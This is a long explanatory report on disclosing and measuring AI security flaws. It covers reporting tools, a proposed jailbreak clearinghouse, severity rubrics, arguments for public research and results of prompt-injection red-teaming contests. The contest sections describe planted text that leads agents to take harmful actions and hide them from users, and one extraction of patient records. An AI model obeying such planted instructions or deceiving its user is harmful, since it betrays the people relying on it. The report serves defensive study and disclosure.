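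The form has six required core fields for the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter, though the tool still accepts anonymous reports. The reporter can answer up to 30 questions in all, including how to reproduce the flaw and when she plans to publish. Developers told the researchers that it matters which exact version the person used and whether she used it through the company's website, a programming interface (API) or another firm's product.

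The tool then suggests recipients, including both developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. She chooses among them and can download the report in a machine-readable format. The tool doesn't keep a copy by default.

If a researcher selects CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses for software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review the report and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also assign a CVE number and publish a notice. This process could save the researcher from having to test a dozen other models herself.

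So far, the demonstration version automatically delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). For everyone else, the tool gives our researcher a well-organised file to send herself. Security researchers helped improve the form by using early versions to report real flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also can't protect the researcher from a lawsuit or make a company respond.

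### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would accept reports all year, check who submitted them, and grade the reports against a common rubric with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the developers to make repairs. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

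The idea has some precedents. In an article for Stanford, Myers reported that researchers there were in talks to try out a similar "Disclosure Coordination Center". The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information on such flaws, though the public does not know how much they use the arrangement.

Companies could make several changes without waiting for a clearinghouse. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, non-disclosure agreements could cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Each company would publish its grading rubric and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals. If the company's leaders overruled the expert, the decision would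 appear in published statistics.

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks, which would make it a target for thieves. FLARE-AI largely avoids this problem by not storing reports, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks and follows up on repairs has to store the reports. The clearinghouse would also depend on developers' money, which would give it the same conflict of interest as paid evaluators unless the developers had no say in its grading.

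### How serious is a jailbreak?

A common rubric already exists in draft for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
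- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The total places the jailbreak on a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated CJS-0, whatever the other answers. Graders may raise the final level if they think the score understates the danger, but they may not lower it. This makes it harder for a company to play down a bad result, although the company could still give low marks on the individual questions.

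Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In the example, no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. The rating therefore depends on what other models and tools can do, which graders have to track.

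According to Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 case, that jailbreak would also have scored at or near zero, because other models could do the same things. The company has an interest in a scale that produces this result, which is a good reason for someone else to do the grading. Because of the last question, a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores lower than one she posts online, so her discretion could make the company treat the repair as less urgent. The framework also doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, for which the companies still use rubrics that outsiders can't see.

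### Can coordinators handle more reports?

The people who process reports of software flaws already have too much work. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Participants described sharp increases in workload, partly because AI tools produce so many reports, including duplicates, false alarms and flaws that don't exist. They found the current demands hard to sustain and said automation had brought limited relief. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the CVE catalogue was growing by an average of 174 flaws a day, up from 132 in 2025.

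Jerry Gamblin, who calculated those averages, told the forum that a longer catalogue is not a catastrophe, because only a small fraction of the flaws need urgent action. This is somewhat reassuring for the catalogue's users, but less so for the staff who have to read every report to find the urgent flaws.

These figures concern ordinary software flaws. Duplicate reports could be a bigger problem for jailbreaks, because anyone can change a few words of a known jailbreak and submit it as new. Security researchers warned the *FLARE-AI* team about this and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. A tool that sends one report to a dozen organisations can also lead to a dozen reviews of the same flaw. A clearinghouse would reduce this duplication if developers trusted its grading, but it would need staff who could judge biological or chemical answers as well as computer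 code.

Reporters can also make their reports easier to handle. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets rules for reporting flaws that its models find in other people's software. A human researcher generally confirms each flaw before Anthropic reports it, and the company contacts a project to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports. Participants in the CVE forum asked for short reports with proof that the flaw is real. For a jailbreak, the most convincing proof may be the dangerous answer, so a coordinator would need to receive it securely or reproduce the result using its own account.

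## Why should research into model security be public, and what are the dangers?

A better system for reporting flaws is useful only if somebody is looking for them. Companies already search their own models for flaws, so the case for public research depends on what they leave undone. "Public" can mean that a government or charity pays for the research, or that anyone can read the results. Research can be public in one sense but not the other, since a government can keep its research secret and companies often publish theirs.

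The argument for public research has four premises:

- different companies' models share flaws, so a company that pays to find one gets only part of the benefit
- companies have reasons to understate the flaws they find
- a varied group of testers finds flaws that a single team misses
- results add up to knowledge only if other people can reproduce them.

### Who benefits when someone finds a shared flaw?

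Suppose ten companies' models share a flaw. Finding it would cost $1 million, and repairing it would save each company $300,000. The search is worth $3 million to the ten companies together, but none of them would pay for it alone. The same problem arises whenever a search costs more than any one company would gain but less than all of them would gain together. Published knowledge of a flaw is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to people outside the companies, such as a customer whose private email an agent would have leaked.

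There is good evidence that models share flaws, at least for prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public contest and reran them on 15 models from nine companies. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 test scenarios. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have made the flaws look more widely shared than they are.

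Companies don't benefit equally from sharing the attacks they find. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, almost never worked on Opus 4.5. The company with the most secure model therefore gains the least from sharing, even though its findings help its competitors the most, so it has little reason to split the cost of searching for attacks.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection, which develops the Beam model, is sponsoring a public bug bounty on prompt injection with other frontier developers. A few large companies that each expect to gain a lot can therefore fund some public security research without a government. But sponsors usually decide what testers look for, and they have less reason to pay for finding flaws that mainly hurt people who aren't their customers.

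### Do companies understate their flaws?

The evidence on this is indirect. The 2025 transparency index found that companies publish much less about risks than about abilities, and FAR.AI has complained that companies dispute how serious its findings are. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr et al., 2026) cites studies which found that developers who call their models open often exaggerate how much they have released.

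All of this fits the premise, but it mostly shows that companies stay silent or present themselves favourably, not that they lie about flaws they know of. Independent researchers are useful either way because they aren't protecting the product they test. They have biases too, because an alarming jailbreak attracts more attention than a safeguard that held, and some work for firms that sell security products.

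### Does it help to have many different testers?

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied only partly supports this premise. They identified five families of attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. Four of these families each came from a single person, and the fifth came from nine people. A few very skilled testers may therefore matter more than a large crowd.

An open contest is still a good way to find those testers, because a company can't know in advance who they are. The approach that worked best also differed between tool-using agents, coding agents and agents that operate a computer screen, so a team that specialises in one type might do badly on the others. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) write in *Gandalf the Red* that automated attackers often produce less varied attacks than people do.

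Neither study compared a crowd with a company's own team on the same model, with the same time and budget. Supporters of this premise therefore rely heavily on examples from cryptography and software, where outsiders have often found flaws that the designers missed.

### The analogy with cryptography

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protection. If a cipher meets this standard, its designers can publish it and let everyone look for weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

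The US government tried both secrecy and openness in developing encryption in the 1990s. Miles Smid, who was responsible for developing a new encryption standard at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the results in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021). In 1993 the government announced SKIPJACK, a classified cipher that came with a key escrow system to let officials with a court order decrypt messages. Because outsiders couldn't examine the cipher, the government asked five experts to do so. They found no significant risk that anybody could break it by a shortcut, but few critics changed their minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, discovered a flaw in the escrow system. Smid wonders whether a larger group of designers would have avoided it.

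The five experts seem to have been right about SKIPJACK, although this history is often told as a simple victory for openness. When the government published the cipher in 1998, people considered it strong for its key length, and the flaw Blaze found was in the system around it. The main problem with the experts' review was that nobody else could check it. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict on an AI company's safeguards has the same problem.

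NIST held an open competition for its next standard, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) record in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that teams from twelve countries submitted 15 ciphers. NIST chose five finalists in August 1999, took public comments on them for almost nine months, and put all 136 sets on its website. It then selected Rijndael, designed by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST did not pay the outside cryptographers who tested the ciphers because it had no money to do so.

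Several things that made this competition work are missing for language models, including a secret that is easy to replace. A bank that suspects someone has stolen its key can replace it in moments and keep the same cipher. A model's most important secret is its weights, which a company can't replace without building another model.

It is also much easier to tell when a cipher has failed. In 1997, volunteers with thousands of computers took 96 days to find a key for DES, the standard that AES replaced, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine did it in 56 hours. Nobody could dispute that they had found the key. Anyone could also calculate how much a longer key would help, because each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. Going from DES's 56 bits to NIST's required minimum of 128 multiplies that number by 2^72, or nearly five billion trillion. There is no comparable formula for how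 much safer another month of safety training makes a model.

The ciphers also stayed the same while people examined them, whereas a frontier developer may replace its model more than once in nine months, leaving some of the findings out of date. Publishing the weaknesses of a losing cipher harmed nobody because nobody depended on it yet, but millions of people may be using a model when a researcher publishes a way around its safeguards.

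### The analogy with software

Software researchers have long argued about full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw as soon as someone finds it. Its supporters say attackers may already know about the flaw and that publicity forces the vendor to fix it. Critics reply that publication lets attackers who didn't know about the flaw exploit it. Coordinated disclosure, described in the previous section, is a compromise between the two positions.

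*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why disclosing a software flaw often does more good than harm, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy wouldn't protect anyone for long.

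The same openness can do harm where these conditions are missing. In 2003 Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels, offices and apartment buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security in a field where repairs are slow and expensive.

Even for software, there is less evidence for openness than its supporters often suggest. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of flaws. The popular saying that every bug is easy to find depends on having enough reviewers, and some flaws in open code went unnoticed for years, presumably because few people were looking for them.

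### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether publishing a finding would help attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors, as well as how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

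Publishing a security flaw makes the biggest difference to attackers of middling ability, because the most skilled can find it themselves and the least skilled can't use it even after reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone". They also reject the common excuse that another team would soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should instead ask what they would want everyone in the field to do.

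They tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by using AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software update can't fix.

The paper came out before ChatGPT and is mostly about the use of AI to attack people and institutions. Flaws in AI models are somewhat different, but the same considerations apply. The table compares model flaws with ordinary software flaws and knowledge that is dangerous in itself.

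| | Could attackers get it anyway? | Is there a good repair? | Can the repair reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in ordinary software | Often | Usually, within weeks | Mostly, through updates |
| Jailbreak of a model on a company's servers | Often, because anyone with an account can experiment | Sometimes, but a new wording may get past it | Yes, for that company's model |
| Jailbreak of a model with downloadable weights | Often, and attackers can also study the weights | Not reliably, without retraining the model | No, because attackers can keep the old copy |
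| Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus | Only those with rare expertise | Sometimes there is no vaccine or treatment | Slowly, if at all |

A jailbreak of a model on a company's servers is therefore closer to a software flaw than to Shevlane and Dafoe's example of telephone fraud. If the company can block the jailbreak, publishing it after the fix does little harm. The danger is greater when other companies' models have the same flaw. An attack that works on the most secure model will probably work on many weaker ones, so publishing it as soon as the first company has fixed its model could expose the other companies' customers.

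The case for secrecy is strongest when research could help people build weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether scientists in the 1960s should have published research on enriching uranium. It would have helped countries build bombs, but a centrifuge design would not have helped anyone build a bomb shelter. Similarly, a biosecurity researcher who gets past a model's safeguards may obtain dangerous instructions along with evidence of the flaw. To repair the safeguards, the company needs to know how they failed, but almost nobody needs to see the instructions.

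Publication may also help defenders less than you would expect from the number of papers on new defences, because published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Models that nobody can recall

A model is most open when its developer releases its weights, training data and training code. Zingg and colleagues call such models fully transparent, and argue that releasing all this can currently help attackers more than defenders.

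People who install a software update protect themselves, so most of them have a reason to do it. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to plan an attack has no such reason, because the update would protect the victims, who may never have used the model. The developer can't withdraw the copy, monitor it or force its owner to use a filter. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer therefore has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and has to judge before release whether the model would be safe enough without them.

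Defenders have more trouble using the openness. A programmer can read source code and often work out what it does, but nobody can do this with billions of numerical weights, and the training data is far too large to check thoroughly. Users can't confirm that the weights came from the published data, because training the same model twice produces different weights and very few organisations could afford to retrain it. Users still have to trust the developer, which removes part of the supposed advantage over a closed model.

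Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models, including closed ones, comes from studying models with downloadable weights. Without such models, independent researchers would depend on companies for nearly everything. But this research doesn't require the most capable models to be open. A university can learn a good deal about how refusals fail from a model that knows too little to help with a weapon.

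The paper's conclusions also apply only to the release of models, so a company would be misusing them if it cited them to justify withholding basic facts about its tests.

### Delay, partial publication and restricted access

Researchers can reduce many of the dangers by choosing when to publish, what to include and who receives the rest.

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019, withholding the larger versions at first because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. Their objection was fair if the aim was to stop everybody. But a delay can still be worthwhile if it slows the many attackers who are less capable than those students, and if defenders use the time to work on a fix.

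Partial publication works because different parts of a finding help different people. Skilled attackers may need only the basic idea, less skilled ones need code they can run, and those without much money benefit most from trained model weights. A researcher can publish the success rate and a general description of a flaw but withhold the code. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing those first, though they warn that attackers can learn from some of these tools.

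Dziemian and colleagues published some of their attacks and restricted access to the rest. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and its American counterpart received everything. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which had worked on any closed model. Outsiders can also ask the organisers to test a model against a larger, private collection of attacks.

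Other researchers have released more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier contest, describes the release of its benchmark as a way to speed up work on defences. Pfister and colleagues published 279,000 attacks from an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. An attack succeeds only if it extracts the password, so a success produces nothing dangerous. Some of the wordings might still work against other products, but publishing them is much safer than publishing attacks that produced real instructions for a weapon. The dataset also gives researchers without special access a large collection of attacks by real people.

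If only a few companies and government institutes hold the full data, other researchers can't check how the organisers counted successes or look for patterns they missed. They have to trust the organisers, much as critics of SKIPJACK had to trust five experts. Secrecy seems acceptable for attacks that still work, but the reason for it weakens once every affected company has fixed or retired its model.

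### How reliable is the published research?

Others can reproduce a published result only if the researchers have described their work well enough, and often they haven't. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers published in 2023 or 2024 at eight leading conferences on security and software engineering. About half the papers concerned the security and safety of language models, and the rest used models for security work such as finding bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common pitfalls.

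Every paper had at least one. The papers themselves discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found or thought likely.

| Pitfall | Papers affected, of 72 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not identifying the exact model | 62, including 9 in part | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Test data in the training data | 47, including 27 where it was only likely | The model may have seen the answers |
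| Applying results to models the researchers didn't test | 34, including 19 in part | The conclusion may be false for those models |

None of the papers that failed to fully identify the model acknowledged the problem. To measure how much it can matter, Evertz and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on each of several versions of OpenAI's models. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next. If a researcher tested an ineffective defence on the earlier version and compared the result with the undefended later version, the defence would appear to reduce successful attacks by about 70%. Readers couldn't detect the error if the paper called both versions "GPT-3.5 Turbo".

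A pitfall doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong. Evertz and colleagues tested seven models for signs that they had memorised a well-known collection of flawed code and found none, although the collection came from prominent public projects. The reviewers' ratings also involved judgement. Their agreement averaged 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and they settled their differences by discussion. Researchers may also have become more careful since 2024.

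Still, the review gives reason to doubt that more research funding alone would improve model security. If standards stayed the same, much of the money would buy results that nobody could reproduce or compare, and companies would have good reason to ignore them. Some remedies cost almost nothing. A funder could require every paper to state the exact model version, the test date and which claims apply only to the models tested. It could also set aside part of each grant for another team to repeat the main experiment before anyone builds on it.

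Evertz and colleagues could find these problems because the papers were public, which is one argument for publishing. Companies' internal research may be better or worse, but outsiders can't review it in the same way. Companies would also have to help researchers meet a higher standard, since nobody can repeat a test on a model version that its developer has withdrawn.

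## What have public red-teaming contests found?

In a public red-teaming contest, the organiser gives outsiders access to one or more AI models, lists what the models should not do, and rewards people who make them do it. Early contests, such as the Generative Red Team event at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, mostly tested chatbots that companies have since replaced. The larger contests since 2025 have mostly tested agents, which can do more damage when an attack works.

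### Contests in 2026

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a challenge called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Entrants plant their attacks in material such as web pages or forum posts. The organisers planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. A person must supervise every agent in the contest, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing something it shouldn't. The company also checks its simulated environments for ways agents could escape and watches for attempts.

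Singapore's government held a much smaller exercise for more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), by IMDA, the country's technology and media agency, describes seven simulated apps, each with a secret code that entrants tried to extract in English and regional languages. Extracting the code counted as success, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. Simple requests were enough to extract the codes from the weakly protected apps. The same request could also fail on one try and succeed on the next.

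The organisers report that one participant needed 58 techniques and just over an hour to get the data out of an app in English, but only a single question in Khmer. This is one case, and a person who had already beaten the English version would have had a head start in Khmer. It still suggests that a company that tests only in English can miss failures that are very easy to trigger, and that a contest with entrants from 14 countries is a cheap way to find them.

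In March 2026 the mobile operators' association GSMA and the Korean firm SelectStar held a contest in Barcelona on models from telecoms companies, including SK Telecom and AT&T. About 130 people took part and 78 submitted results, according to ZDNet Korea's *"130명 몰렸다"…MWC26 달군 '글로벌 AI 레드팀 챌린지' 흥행 성공* (2026). The winner received €1,000 and a ticket to the next year's trade fair. Entrants and judges did not know which company each model came from. The organisers gave the companies the findings to help them improve their services, and chose not to rank the models or expose their flaws. These terms probably made it easier to recruit companies, but the public learned little beyond the attendance figures.

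### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The fullest public record comes from an earlier Gray Swan contest on the same kind of attack. Dziemian and colleagues analysed its results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models from nine companies. They succeeded against every model, including Meta's, which the company had trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

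In each of the 41 scenarios, a user had given an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and the entrant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. The entrant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking an important email as read. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide this from the user, who would normally see only its final answer. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 10, with 7 as the pass mark. The organisers used both checks in 32 scenarios and only one in the other nine. They based the pass mark on experience from earlier contests and did not test it on data from this one.

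Entrants saw the models under random aliases, so they could not target those reputed to be easy to attack. They could try an attack, read the agent's reply and submit the attack for judging only if it looked promising. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes.

Every model failed at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so entrants did not seem to be running out of flaws to find when the contest ended.

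Attack success depended more on the model than on the strategy. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, whose success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%, while the most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as the most resistant. The strategies' success rates may be similar partly because a typical attempt combined four strategies. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its failure rate was weak, and with only 13 models it could easily be due to chance.

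### Two earlier contests

UK AISI and Gray Swan held a larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, on models that are now old. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymous models, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. The contest covered 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, which the organisers released in four waves. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, reports nearly 2,000 entrants.

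UK AISI helped judge the entries, and four days before the contest closed, Gray Swan (2025) announced that UK AISI's American counterpart had joined as a second judge. The attacks were more varied than in the later Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* shows an entrant who posed as an ordinary user and, over several messages, got an agent to disclose another patient's medical records. In the Arena, an entrant had one chance to plant a text and could not reply to the agent.

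Microsoft ran a contest from December 2024 to February 2025 in which entrants attacked specific defences against prompt injection. The company wanted to improve those defences and raise awareness of the attacks, according to its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the results, explains that researchers had seldom tested such defences systematically against attackers who adapt to them. The organisers published the data for anyone to download.

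### One contest, several success rates

Someone who wants to quote a single figure from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena can choose among very different ones, all correct:

- 3.2% of attempts succeeded (8,648 of 271,588)
- 12.8% of submissions succeeded (8,648 of 67,634)
- 100% of models failed at least once (13 of 13).

The result for a single model can vary as much, depending on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but entrants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%). The per-attempt rate is useful for comparing models under the same rules, while the per-scenario rate better shows how many kinds of task a determined attacker could disrupt.

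The 2025 contest has the same problem. *Current State of AI Agent Security* summarises a talk by Zou, one of the contest's organisers, and gives both a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 chats. Gray Swan's totals work out at about one success in 29 attempts.

The rule about hiding the attack also changed the Arena's results a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of cases, and about 53% of those passed the second check, on concealment, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Only 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that check. The rest usually failed because its answer gave the attack away or didn't mislead the user. If the organisers had counted the harmful action alone, Gemini's rate would have roughly doubled and Opus's roughly quadrupled. A company worried about spying or deception would want the stricter rule, but when the harm is immediate, as when an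 agent deletes files, telling the user afterwards helps little.

### How the rules shape the result

The table compares the two Gray Swan contests with two run by companies that sell related products. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* describes a month-long contest by the security company Pangea. The cryptocurrency platform Stormrae (2026) announced the results of its own contest in a press release, and its numbers call for more caution than the others.

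| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Success rate per attempt | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2% | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user |
| UK AISI and Gray Swan, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | 3.4% | One of 44 harmful behaviours |
| Pangea | More than 800 | Nearly 330,000 | About 10% | Getting past basic guardrails |
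| Stormrae | 14,959 | 64,526 | 0.008% | Winning money from a single agent |

The highest rate is more than a thousand times the lowest. This gap is very weak evidence of whose models were more secure, because the contests had different tasks and different entrants. Stormrae's entrants paid for credits to take part and averaged about four attempts each. Those in the Arena averaged 585 attempts and could practise before submitting.

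#### Open crowds and selected experts

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. But he said that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the best entrants to do professional testing. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in presenting the Arena as a source of talent, but the numbers from the earlier contest also suggest that few people take part actively.

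About 50 of the 464 entrants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena made 88% of the attempts, so the contest mostly tested the models against this small group. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes, so persistence may explain much of what looks like skill.

Selected experts are the better choice when the material is too dangerous for a crowd. Gray Swan also runs private contests, in which vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements sometimes attack models that have no guardrails. Researchers can use these contests to study things they can't study in a public one, such as what a model would do if its safeguards failed, but outsiders rarely learn the results.

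#### What the prizes reward

Prize money averaged about $4.60 per successful attack in the Arena and $2.80 in the 2025 contest, while a bug bounty can pay tens of thousands of dollars for one universal jailbreak. Most entrants must therefore have had reasons besides money to take part, such as curiosity, reputation or the hope of a job. The ten people with the most successes in 2025 could get fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, according to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*.

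A ranking by number of successes encourages people to repeat what works on the weakest models. The 2025 organisers set some money aside to encourage other kinds of work. The first 50 newcomers to break a model won $100 each, and the 20 people who found the most distinct cases of a model refusing something harmless won $500 each. Singapore's organisers instead tied the points for each task to how many people solved it, which can make a rare success worth more than a common one.

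#### Test copies and live products

Most contests use test copies that can be easier to attack than the product on sale. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the organisers asked companies to switch off the filters around their models, and switched off most models' reasoning. The results therefore describe the models without the filters that customers' versions have. Safeguards can make a very large difference. Anthropic's own tests of an agent that operates a web browser found an attack success rate of 31.5% without the additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*.

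Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public Arena is a guardrailed version. This could mean that the filters are now on, or only that the models have had their usual refusal training. Anyone comparing Indirect Prompt Injection Black with the earlier contest would need to know which he meant.

A contest on the live product would come closest to what customers face, but it could put real users' data at risk, and the company might change the product during the contest. Test copies also let the organisers give every entrant the same conditions.

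#### One model or many

In a contest on one model or defence, all entrants attack the same target, so a good result is more impressive. A contest with many models spreads their effort, but it lets the organisers compare companies and see whether an attack on one model works on others. The comparison is still rough because the number of attempts varies between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000, although most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

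Researchers can avoid the uneven effort by doing the testing themselves. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to break each one reliably.

### From a contest to everyday risk

One confirmed success in a contest proves that a flaw exists, whatever the entrant's motives or the prize. But a contest's success rate doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against ordinary users, mainly because most of what an agent reads contains no attack.

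If one web page in 100,000 contained an attack (a figure invented for this example) and an agent read 10,000 pages a day, it would meet an attack every ten days. At the Arena's 0.5% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5, one would succeed about every five and a half years. At the 8.5% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one would succeed about every four months. A company with a thousand such agents would suffer a successful attack every other day with Opus 4.5 and more than eight a day with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest supplies only the success rate in this calculation, which is the share of attacks that succeed, not the share of web pages that will take over an agent.

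Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single planted text. Entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action would count as a success. A real attacker would often have to guess both. However, the rates are averages over every attempt, including first tries and failed experiments, so an attacker with a list of the attacks that worked would do much better.

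In other tests, Opus 4.5's failure rate varied widely with the quality of the attacks and the number of attempts allowed. When the organisers reran a collection of the successful attacks, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, five times its rate in the contest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate Gray Swan benchmark in which "very strong" attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

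Chance also affects the count. The organisers judged each attack only once per model, and many successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. BetaNews reports that in Pangea's contest, an attack that had failed could later succeed with the same wording. A model's total may not change much, since these chance successes and failures partly cancel out.

### What companies and governments did with the results

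Governments use the contests partly to improve their own tests. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American government centre CAISI, explains that fixed sets of attacks go out of date because real attackers keep inventing new ones and adapt them to each target. CAISI helped design the analysis of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and planned to use the entrants' attacks to improve its own security measurements. It also thinks that comparing models in this way can help customers choose between them.

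Outside researchers have used the small part of the data that is public. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, tests its filter on the 95 published attacks. The filter caught 25 and raised no false alarms on 28 harmless texts. The researchers warn that the attacks are not a representative sample, because the organisers published only attacks that had failed on every closed model. A filter that stopped all 95 might still miss the attacks defenders most need to study, which are those that worked on the most secure models.

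It is harder to find out what the companies changed. Anthropic has reported results on the benchmark that came out of the 2025 contest, for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat compared the published tests of four companies and found that OpenAI relied on its own set of known attacks, Meta used a different public benchmark, and Google published no figure for prompt injection. The contests have therefore changed what at least one company publishes about its tests, but customers still cannot use the published results to compare all four.

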